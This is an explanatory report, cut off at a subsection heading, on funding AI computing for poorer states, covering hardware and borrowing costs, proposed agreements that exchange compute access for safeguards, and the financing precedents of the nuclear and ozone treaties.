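# Subsidies, credits and insurance for AI computing in poorer states

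## What AI computing costs a poorer state

AI computing, or compute, is the processing power needed to train, adapt and run artificial-intelligence models. Most of it is in the United States. Poorer states, which the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income, have very little, and they pay more than rich states do when they borrow to buy it. Grants, loans, credit guarantees and insurance could make up part of the difference. States could organise this help through a multilateral AI agreement, in which many states accept rules on advanced AI and the poorer members get access to computing. Such an agreement is so far only a proposal, and no programme of this kind exists, but the prices of the machines make its costs easier to estimate.

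### Chips, data centres and rented machines

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, whose H100, released in 2022, has become analysts' standard unit for counting computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and that most big AI companies want more than they can get. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

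An AI data centre is a building that holds thousands of these chips, along with their servers, network, power supply and cooling. Cloud computing means renting such machines over the internet, usually by the hour. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Most of these companies rent out part of their share.

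How much computing a state needs depends on what it wants to do with a model. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a hypothetical but typical small model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 7 × 10²³ operations. A single H100 chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its peak, would need about 500,000 hours, so a developer would use a thousand chips for about three weeks.

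Fine-tuning adapts a model by continuing its training on a much smaller body of text, such as one country's farming advice in its own languages. For 100 million tokens, the same rule gives about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or a little over three hours on one chip. Running the finished model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, but this computation recurs with every question. A million answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, require three times as much arithmetic each day as the whole adaptation. In practice they take more than three times the chip time, because a chip running a model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

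The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, a 2023 model. A state with $100 million to spend cannot compete with the leading laboratories in training frontier models, but it can adapt open models and run them for many people.

### Who has the machines

Using customs records, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI computing acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) puts the American share for the first half of 2026 alone at 78 percent, so the concentration is growing. The American share is similar when measured by electrical capacity instead of chips. *AI climate trajectories shaped by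 growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identifies 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented data centres worldwide in 2024, 67 percent of it in the United States.

Unlike these estimates, the World Bank's figures separate poorer states from the rest, but they include ordinary data centres as well as AI ones. The first column below counts co-location centres, where several customers rent space for their own machines.

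| Country group | Share of co-location capacity, June 2025 | Share of US cloud exports, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-income | 77% | 84% |
| Upper-middle-income | 18% | 14% |
| Lower-middle-income | 5% | 2% |
| Low-income | under 0.1% | 0% |

Low-income countries have 9 percent of the world's people. Lower-middle-income countries take an even smaller share of American cloud exports (second column) than they have of data centres, even though countries without data centres can rent computing from abroad. The World Bank cautions that trade statistics probably miss a good deal of cloud use. Even so, the lack of local machines cannot be the whole explanation. Weak demand, slow connections and scarce skills also contribute.

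Africa has about a fifth of the world's population but, by every recent count, one percent or less of its data-centre capacity. *Data Centres* (2026), by the property consultancy Knight Frank, lists 410 megawatts live in Africa in 2025 out of 59,962 worldwide and forecasts 547 out of 73,631 for 2026, or about 0.7 percent in both years. ITWeb reports that the Africa Data Centres Association puts the share at 0.6 percent and expects it to stay there even if developers finish every announced project. An official of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, gave a round figure of one percent in The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power*. None of these sources counts AI machines separately. A single one-gigawatt AI data centre has more than twice the capacity that Knight Frank lists for all of Africa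 in 2025.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that world AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. At that pace, a state whose capacity stays the same would lose more than two-thirds of its share of the world total in a year.

### Owning, renting and sharing

A state can buy machines, rent them, or share a regional facility with its neighbours. A state that buys has sole use of the hardware but bears the full cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives modelled costs for a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment: $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the up-front cost spread over the lives of the equipment, the total is about $8.5 billion a year. Servers, including chips, account for 60 percent.

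The rest of the up-front bill covers the building, its internal network, the electrical substation and the fibre-optic cable to outside networks. Power is the largest running cost, but at roughly $590 million a year it is only 7 percent of the total. That estimate uses Epoch AI's inputs: 8.34 US cents per kilowatt-hour, machines at 71 percent of full load, and 14 percent extra for cooling and other overheads. The other running costs are staff, maintenance, land, water and taxes.

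A renter pays none of these costs directly. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The customer can start small and stop at any time, but must also pay for an internet connection, the provider's charges for moving data out, and the salaries of people who know how to use the service. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes how African firms and researchers have mostly had to use cloud centres in Europe or the United States, with slower responses and higher data-transit costs. Whether owning or renting is the better use of money depends largely on how busy the machines would be.

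Sharing a data centre spreads the fixed costs of building, power supply and specialist staff over several countries, each of which might be too small to fill one alone. The World Bank recommends sharing for small states with good digital infrastructure, and points to the "data embassy" as a legal arrangement that makes it easier to accept. Estonia keeps its own servers in a data embassy in Luxembourg, which has the same rights as an ordinary embassy. The partners still have to agree on who pays what, whose law applies and who gets priority when the machines are full.

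### Why a poor buyer pays more

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of what makes data centres competitive, finds that computing equipment accounts for most of the investment and sells at similar prices worldwide. The extra cost to a poorer state comes from the conditions under which it buys and uses the equipment.

Interest is the most predictable of these costs. A borrower who repays a sum *P* in *n* equal yearly instalments at interest rate *r* pays *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ) each year. For $100 million repaid over five years, the yearly payment is $23.1 million at 5 percent and $27.7 million at 12 percent (both rates are illustrative). The borrower at 12 percent pays 20 percent more each year for an identical machine, or $23 million more over the life of the loan. Lenders charge the higher rate because they fear they may not be repaid, and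 the World Bank lists political instability, economic uncertainty and unpredictable regulation among the things that deter foreign investors.

The state also faces currency risk, because suppliers and foreign banks want dollars while it collects taxes and fees in its own money. If the dollar gains 10 percent a year against that money, the fifth annual instalment costs 61 percent more in local currency than it would have at the exchange rate on the day the state signed. A loan in local currency shifts this risk to the lender, who charges for bearing it.

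Power outages add more to the cost of AI computing than high electricity prices do. In Epoch AI's model, doubling the price of electricity would add about 7 percent to the yearly cost. If a data centre has no backup and the grid supplies it only four hours in five, the same costs for chips, building and debt are spread over 20 percent fewer working hours, so each hour costs 25 percent more. Generators and batteries solve this problem but add costs of their own.

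A weak grid also delays a data centre's opening. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. No comparable estimate exists for low-income countries, but delay does more harm where interest rates are high, because interest accrues on the loan while unused chips lose value. Rich countries face long delays too. In the same study, Germany ranks last because its projects take longest. India, a lower-middle-income country, ranks fifth and would rise to second if it built a year faster.

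Small orders are harder to price because most AI chips have no list price, and Epoch AI notes that what buyers pay varies with the customer, the volume and the timing. A ministry that wants a thousand chips has little bargaining power when hyperscalers order hundreds of thousands. It must also hire engineers and guards for a small site, though the same staff could look after a larger one.

A 10 percent import duty on $60 million of servers adds $6 million to a private buyer's costs, while a government that buys servers for itself is partly paying itself. Many states charge no duty on computers under a World Trade Organization agreement on information technology, but others never joined it. Renting computing abroad avoids the duty, the loan and reliance on the local grid, but the currency risk remains because cloud providers generally bill in dollars or base their local prices on the dollar.

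### How fast chips age

Chips usually become uneconomic before they wear out. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's H100 chip module, without the server, sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The World Bank gives a price of $30,000 to $40,000 for Blackwell, the next generation. Performance has risen much faster than price. Across all AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, the amount of computing a dollar buys grew by about 49 percent a year, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. Most of that gain came when Blackwell arrived.

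How long a machine stays useful depends on the job. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, and chips keep running models for longer than that. In the one-gigawatt cost model, the yearly bill falls from about $13 billion to $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years instead of three.

### Who lends and gives

Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Financing the AI Triad* that a poorer state's first data centres and computing access offer private investors too little return, and so need patient funding through grants and loans to governments. They also say that no published research has tested which kinds of finance work for building AI capacity in low-income settings.

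Development banks, such as the World Bank and the African Development Bank, are lenders that governments own jointly. They borrow cheaply because their rich members back them, and they lend to poorer states for longer and at lower rates than a commercial bank would.

Export-credit agencies are government bodies, such as the Export-Import Bank of the United States, that help foreigners buy goods from the agency's home country. They lend to the buyer, or guarantee or insure another lender's loan, generally on the condition that the supplier is from that country.

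Aid donors are governments and private foundations that give money or services, or lend on very generous terms. The amounts they provide for AI are often small compared with the cost of a data centre. In 2025, for example, the Gates Foundation and Rwanda announced $7.5 million for a hub to spread AI in health care, farming and schools.

### A $100 million example

This example is invented and uses round numbers. A lower-middle-income state wants a computing system that costs $100 million, installed and ready to run, and has a useful life of five years. It can borrow the full amount commercially, in dollars, at 12 percent, and repay it in five equal yearly instalments.

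In Epoch AI's American model, a megawatt of capacity costs $38 million. At that price, a $100 million loan buys about 2.6 megawatts, or between 1,000 and 2,000 modern chips, though a small buyer would probably get less. The state repays $138.7 million in instalments of $27.7 million, and $38.7 million of the total is interest. Running costs at American prices would add around $2.4 million a year.

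The table compares the debt with the cost of buying new hardware of the same performance, assuming that performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year.

| End of year | Debt still owed ($ million) | Cost of equal performance, new ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 84.3 | 67.1 |
| 2 | 66.6 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 46.9 | 30.2 |
| 4 | 24.8 | 20.3 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 13.6 |

Until it pays the last instalment, the state owes more than a replacement would cost, so a lender who took the machine as security would hold something worth less than the debt. However, the right-hand column probably understates resale value. It applies the trend for chips to the whole system, including buildings, and old chips have held their price better than the trend implies. The H100 lost only about 13 percent between 2023 and 2025, and four years after its release it still rents for $2.74 an hour.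 Buyers still pay for old chips because newer ones are scarce, and a lender could count on that only while the shortage lasts.

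## Computing access as part of a multilateral AI agreement

A lender who considers only the machine has good reason to refuse the $100 million loan. Governments might still finance it, even at a loss, if the borrower gave them something else they wanted. Under the proposals for a multilateral AI agreement, a state would get help obtaining computing in return for safeguards. It would accept rules on how people within its borders develop advanced AI, let outsiders check compliance, and help keep chips away from buyers who have not accepted the rules.

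The model for including computing access in a multilateral AI agreement is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and opened their nuclear sites to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA also helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation.

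A similar exchange for computing rests on five premises:

1. Safeguards cost a poorer state something, so it has a reason to ask for compensation.
2. The state values computing enough to accept it as compensation.
3. Suppliers can withhold computing from states that stay outside.
4. The state can rely on the promised help for years.
5. The help does not strengthen a state that later leaves.

### Three proposed agreements

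*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group of states bound by three linked commitments. Members would regulate the most advanced AI systems at home, under standards aimed only at catastrophic risks. The members that gain most from AI would fund programmes to spread the benefits, especially to members in the Global South. All members would coordinate export controls and security rules so that outsiders could not undercut the arrangement. The proposal is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to spread civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

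Each commitment supports the others. Shared benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation and export controls. The controls also give members a reason to comply, because expulsion would cut them off from advanced chips and models.

O'Keefe would let recipients choose among subsidised use of finished models, help adapting them to local needs, computing reserved for running them, training for local staff, and cash. He also wants recipients to help shape the whole agreement from the beginning, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. His main warning is that a badly designed scheme could let a state collect chips and model weights (the parameters of a trained model), then break its promises and keep both. He says the agreement would probably need a sizable budget and that funding has been a persistent problem in arms control, but he leaves the design of a funding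 mechanism to later work.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear governance. One, an International AI Agency, would have a dual mandate like the IAEA's, to spread the benefits of advanced AI and to ensure as far as it can that nobody develops or uses it unsafely. It would write safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access, which could include training people and building computing infrastructure. Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly; the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree its model text on inspections.

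His second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would press states to comply with the agency's safeguards. Its parties would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply. They would first give each chip an identity number and record it in a registry, then add custody records and random audits, and then require security features on the chips themselves. They would begin withholding chips only after these steps. The restriction would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made worldwide.

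Belfield mostly treats access to chips as permission to import them. He describes no loan, grant or fund for a state that has permission but lacks the money. Anne Bouverot, who led France's preparations for its AI summit, proposed a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. Belfield mentions this proposal, but neither of his institutions depends on it.

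The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. By default, the coalition would approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else.

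In this draft, being allowed to own AI chips under monitoring is itself an incentive to join. Scher and colleagues argue that a country inside the agreement can own and use the chips without provoking other states to stop it. They also mention access to AI infrastructure as a possible incentive, but do not develop the idea.

Their draft is the most specific of the three about money. The members of its Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, pay for the coalition's regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale the Council sets. That budget supports the coalition's own organs. The articles on chips make it easier for a poorer member to get permission to buy them, but the member must still find the money. Permission alone would not reduce the $138.7 million that the borrower at 12 percent must repay.

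### What states could share, and why

A supplier could offer benefits other than computing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) sorts the possible benefits by the stage of the AI industry they come from.

| Kind of sharing | Forms it could take | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Shared computing pools, subsidised chips or cloud time, data, training for engineers | Security risks, high cost, little use for one input without the others |
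| Access to finished AI systems | Subsidised or cheaper subscriptions, downloadable models, applications for health or farming | Misuse, poor internet connections, high cost |
| Financial proceeds | Cash transfers, shares in AI companies, a global fund | Companies' duties to shareholders, disputes over who should receive the money |

Dennis and colleagues also distinguish three motives a donor may have. It may want faster and more inclusive economic growth in poorer countries. It may want to support their technological self-determination, their ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit their own needs. Or it may have geopolitical aims, such as persuading other states to adopt safety standards, discouraging a race to build dangerous systems, or winning allies.

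Offering computing access in exchange for safeguards mainly serves geopolitical aims, and a donor's aims affect which instrument it chooses. A donor concerned with growth can give cash and accept that the recipient may spend it on roads. One that wants to support self-determination has a reason to finance machines that the state owns. A supplier that wants compliance will tend to prefer renting out computing, because it can stop the service. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), tries to serve all these aims by combining redistribution and technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

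### The cost of safeguards

Under the looser proposals, the limits on training would barely affect a poorer state. Belfield uses 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny. Training the small 8-billion-parameter model described earlier takes less than a hundredth of that. A cluster of 2,000 H100s, running at the speed assumed there, would take about four years to reach the threshold.

The administrative burden is more substantial. To import advanced chips under the Secure Chips Agreement, a state would need a certified system for regulating frontier training, even if nobody in the country could afford a frontier training run. It would also have to track its chips and satisfy auditors. These requirements would be hard on a ministry with few engineers, though nobody has yet estimated the burden.

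The draft treaty on superintelligence would require much more. Adapting the small model to local farming advice would still need no approval, since the job is about 2,000 times smaller than the monitoring threshold. Training the same model from scratch would fall in the monitored band, so the state would have to show its code and data to the coalition's staff, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The $100 million system would need continuous monitoring regardless of its use, and the state would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any of its AI chips.

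States may also worry about the industries they hope to have later. Dennis and colleagues expect some countries with small AI sectors to stay out if they think membership would hold those sectors back. Joining can therefore burden a state, but the size of the burden and the compensation the state could reasonably demand vary widely with the agreement.

Suppliers still have a reason to want countries that could never train a frontier model to join the agreement. Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers with lax rules, as tax havens attract money. A small state with a data centre and no safeguards could become one if someone else paid for the chips.

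### Computing or cash

Computing is of little use to a poorer state without engineers, data and steady electricity, and its value also depends on internet access. Dennis and colleagues point out that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and that only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

At prices from around the start of 2025, a month of moderate use of a leading model cost about $18, or 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. The price of a given amount of use was already falling quickly, and many people could download good models for free. People who do this pay only for the computing that runs the model.

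A government can spend cash on computing or on anything else, so a rational government would prefer $100 million in cash to $100 million of computing. The exceptions are when suppliers ration computing, so that the government cannot buy it on the open market, or when the donor will not give cash. O'Keefe's menu avoids this problem by including cash, but this also weakens the link between the compensation and anything a supplier could later withhold.

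### Withholding chips from outsiders

Suppliers start from a strong position. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies hold more than 90 percent of the chip supply chain by value. Belfield reports that many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control. He adds that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they age quickly.

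Conditional access to chips also already exists. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which proposes tying chip exports to safety, cites the deal under which the US government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The deal shows that the US government will bargain over access, but because the condition was money, it is little evidence of whether the government would bargain for safety.

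China is the main weakness in this premise. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that Chinese models trail the leading American ones by about seven months. A frontier developer may find that gap intolerable, but a health ministry that wants to answer patients' questions in four languages probably would not notice it. If Chinese suppliers will sell chips or cloud time without safeguards, the threat of exclusion is weakest against the states that the financing is meant to attract.

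Scher and colleagues address this by including China in the coalition, and they expect that the two powers together could draw in nearly every other state. But their draft would let non-members keep renting monitored computing in member countries unless the coalition chose to forbid it. A state with modest computing needs could then stay out and still get most of what it wanted.

Their draft treaty restricts research on better chips, whereas Belfield's argument about stockpiling depends on chips continuing to improve. Under the treaty, old chips would stay useful for longer. That would make them better security for a loan, but it would also make a stockpile more valuable to a state planning to break away. The draft therefore lets the Executive Council cap yearly chip production, leaving room to replace old chips and expand modestly.

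### A promise that lasts for years

The example loan runs for five years, but American policy on chip exports has changed within months. In January 2025 the US government introduced a rule that tied access to advanced chips to security conditions, and it withdrew the rule in May. A finance minister who had signed a five-year plan based on the January terms would have had to start again before the first instalment was due.

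Donor countries also have a poor record of meeting aid targets, and no court can reliably make them pay. The United Nations has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded it in 2023. They warn that broken promises can do harm. A state that has built public services around donated computing may be more vulnerable after a sudden withdrawal than if it had never received any.

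Some specialists want the promise to be binding. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, ask the G7 group of rich democracies to establish "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to computing, data, models and platforms. The record of nuclear and ozone assistance probably matters too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that states will have more confidence in a condition for ending restrictions if a similar one worked in an earlier agreement, and the same is probably true of promises to pay.

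This premise has the least support of the five. A donor could make its promise credible by paying in full at the start and letting the recipient state own the machines, but O'Keefe warns about that arrangement.

### When a member leaves

How dangerous a departing state would be depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A state that left with 2,000 H100s could, at the speed assumed above, perform 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks, enough for a training run that the draft treaty on superintelligence forbids to everyone. If the threshold were instead 10²⁶ operations, the same chips would need about four years to reach it and would be obsolete before they finished.

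The draft treaty treats chips differently from the equipment that makes them. Chips last a few years, but a factory could keep producing them long after its owner had left the treaty. Transfers of manufacturing equipment therefore need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which must consider the risk that the buyer will withdraw. The draft also gathers chips into declared sites that other states could disable more easily, and allows remote switches as one of several technical safeguards against defection.

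Rented computing largely removes the risk that a state will leave the agreement and keep the assets, because the supplier can end the service as soon as the state leaves. But the supplier can also end it at any other time and for any other reason, which makes the promise of access less valuable to the state. Dennis and colleagues describe how a supplier could coerce a state that has come to depend on foreign AI for its public services, by threatening to cut it off unless it adopts some unrelated policy.

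Having an independent body judge compliance could ease the conflict. In Belfield's scheme, the agency would help to establish whether a state complied, and exporters would act on the finding. A supplier that cut off a certified member would at least be openly breaking a rule. The draft treaty gives control of its remote switches to the Executive Council, which would have to act by consensus. That requirement protects a poorer member from either great power acting alone, but not from the two acting together.

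### Haves, have-nots and the authors of the terms

The NPT recognises five states as nuclear powers and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. Dennis and colleagues note that these other members accepted this for the sake of security, but that the inequality has become steadily more contentious. A chip agreement could create a similar inequality, with a few countries training advanced models and the others applying for permission to import hardware.

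Belfield expects his Secure Chips Agreement to face this criticism and answers that the alternative is no more equal. American export controls already affect the whole world market, have bipartisan support, and will probably last. His agreement would at least show excluded states how to regain access. This is a good answer for China, which the controls target, but much less persuasive for a country that can buy chips freely today, because the agreement would add a condition to its access. Dennis and colleagues describe a harsher version, in which powerful states introduce new controls and then offer to relax them in exchange for concessions.

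The nuclear comparison also understates what a state gives up. O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A country can run its hospitals and schools normally without enriched uranium, but doing so without AI chips may become harder.

Scher and colleagues avoid part of the objection, because their ban on large training runs also binds the United States and China. But control remains very unequal. Those two countries set policy, approve inspections and can each veto the technical staff, while other members may join the Council's debates only when it invites them. The practical defence of this arrangement is that no agreement can work without the two leading powers, a small council can act quickly, and other states can bargain for seats.

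Another complaint is about who writes the terms. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing schemes are on course to reinforce American and Chinese power. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually haven't received a fair share of the resulting products. They also point to space, where most countries have been left behind despite the promise to benefit all humankind. They would prefer poorer states to organise first and negotiate together. India might have the leverage to lead them because it is an enormous market for AI companies.

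O'Keefe accepts the complaint and would put recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share. Dennis and colleagues also accept it. They recommend a permanent forum for such talks and suggest the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a possible host. Even so, researchers at American and British institutions wrote all three of the proposals above, and a poorer government would be entitled to ask to start afresh.

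### Existing agreements in December 2026

The newest treaty comes from China. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), bringing the total to at least 37 signatories, several of them poorer states. The organisation could become a channel for Chinese computing and so rival any American-led bargain, but it has not yet produced a programme that finances computing in return for safeguards.

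The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but creates no fund for computing. The declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul are non-binding political statements. The UN has proposals for funding AI capacity in poorer countries, but they do not offer this funding in exchange for safeguards.

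The United States could offer the most computing access but currently shows no wish to. President Trump rejected international regulation of AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, according to AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Unless that position changes, an agreement of the kind O'Keefe or Belfield describes would lack its main supplier, and the draft treaty on superintelligence would lack one of the two members that are supposed to pay for it.

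## How earlier treaties paid for technology transfer

Governments promised technology to poorer states in several earlier treaties, but no government has agreed to pay for computing under an AI agreement. Three cases with long records are nuclear energy, ozone protection and intellectual property. The ozone treaty set up a fund that has financed more than 10,000 projects. Nuclear assistance has relied mostly on voluntary contributions, and suppliers later had to retrieve some of what they had sent. The intellectual-property treaty obliges rich states to encourage technology transfer but has no fund.

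### Nuclear energy

American help with reactors began before any treaty required it. In 1954, a few months after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech, Congress changed the law to let the United States share civilian nuclear technology. From 1955 the US government offered friendly countries half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000, or roughly $4 million in today's money. These small reactors make neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotopes, and produce no electricity. Recipients promised to use them peacefully and accepted American inspections. The Soviet Union ran a similar programme for its partners.

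The fuel caused more trouble than the reactors. Uranium is easier to make into a bomb when it contains more of the isotope uranium-235. It counts as highly enriched when that share is 20 percent or more, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. The first American exports stayed at or below 20 percent. By the 1960s both superpowers were shipping fuel close to weapons grade, because it lasted longer in the reactor and gave stronger neutron beams. The grants helped pay for reactors, but no one set aside money to return the fuel to the countries that supplied it.

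The suppliers spent decades replacing and removing the weapons-usable fuel they had exported. In 1978 the United States began helping reactors switch to fuel that was harder to use in a weapon. In 1996 it started a programme to take back used American fuel, charging high-income countries a fee and covering the cost for the others. In August 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA removed 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about two bombs, from an institute near Belgrade. A private foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gave that project $5 million for clean-up work that the US government could not fund. More than 30 countries have now given up all their highly enriched uranium. Ghana did so in 2017 and Nigeria in 2018, more than sixty years after Eisenhower's speech. China had supplied both reactors through IAEA projects.

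Canada helped pay for an Indian research reactor as development aid, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India had promised peaceful use, but the agreements did not provide for effective inspections. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor, and described the test as peaceful.

By then two treaties governed nuclear assistance. Article II of the IAEA's 1956 statute directs the agency to enlarge atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes. Article IV of the NPT affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges those able to help to cooperate in developing it, with consideration for poorer regions. The article does not set an amount, a division of the cost or a deadline.

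The IAEA's technical cooperation programme carries out much of this duty. It provides equipment, training and expert advice for work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and pest control. Most of the money comes from a Technical Cooperation Fund. Members agree a yearly target for the fund, which was around €90 million in the early 2020s. Each member has a suggested share, but payment is voluntary. Inspections, by contrast, are funded mainly from the agency's regular budget, which members must pay. Developing countries have asked for decades that assistance money be "sufficient, assured and predictable". Recipients also pay 5 percent of the cost of their national programmes. A separate IAEA fuel bank holds uranium for states whose suppliers cut them off.

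Aid depended only loosely on good conduct. Any IAEA member can apply for aid, including Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. The US Government Accountability Office (2009), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, found that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria together received more than $55 million in technical cooperation from 1997 to 2007, while the US government listed all four as sponsors of terrorism. The agency's board can stop projects, but it halted 22 of Iran's 55 only in 2007, after years of dispute over Iran's enrichment work and after the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions.

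Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance spreads weapons. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that states receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This correlation may partly reflect which states ask for that help. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that energy programmes give a state more technical means to build weapons but also expose it to more scrutiny and the threat of sanctions. Most technical cooperation has nothing to do with the fuel cycle, and equipment such as radiotherapy machines is of little use for making a bomb. The risk came from a narrow group of items, and suppliers increased it by choosing the more dangerous version of the fuel.

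The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends the IAEA's pairing of inspections with technical assistance as a model for AI, as Belfield's proposal does. IAEA members are required to fund inspections, but their contributions to technical assistance, which poorer states value more, are voluntary.

### Ozone protection

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* recounts that developing countries hesitated to ratify it because they feared the cost of compliance and the effect on their development. In 1990 the members agreed in London to add a financial mechanism, the Multilateral Fund. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.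 The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a state that stayed out lost some of that trade as well as the Fund's money.

Under the central rule, in the Ozone Secretariat's text of *Article 10*, the mechanism "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of developing members' compliance. An incremental cost is what a country spends to obey the treaty beyond what it would otherwise have spent. "Agreed" means donors and recipients must settle the figure together. Rich members pay in proportion to the scale used to divide up the United Nations budget, and the money must be additional to other aid.

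The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* lists the costs that qualify for funding, including converting a factory, buying patents and designs, paying royalties, retraining staff and retiring equipment early. The Fund must choose the most cost-effective option and take savings into account. It covers higher running costs only for a transition period.

In an invented example of the calculation, a refrigerator factory replaces its CFC production line for $900,000. The price includes $200,000 for the capacity to make more refrigerators than the old line could. The new chemical costs more, but the factory saves some energy. The agreed transition period is two years.

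| Item | Factory's cost ($) | Incremental cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| New production line | 900,000 | 700,000 |
| Licence, designs and retraining | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Dearer chemicals, 150,000 a year for two years | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Energy savings, 50,000 a year for two years | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | 1,000,000 |

The Fund pays $1 million. The owner pays the other $200,000, which is for enlarging the factory, because the treaty did not require a bigger one. The owner also pays any higher running costs from the third year on. Both sides can check most of these figures against invoices and the factory's past accounts. The $200,000 is the hardest to check, since the owner has a reason to describe an expansion as a conversion.

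#### Equal votes and three-year budgets

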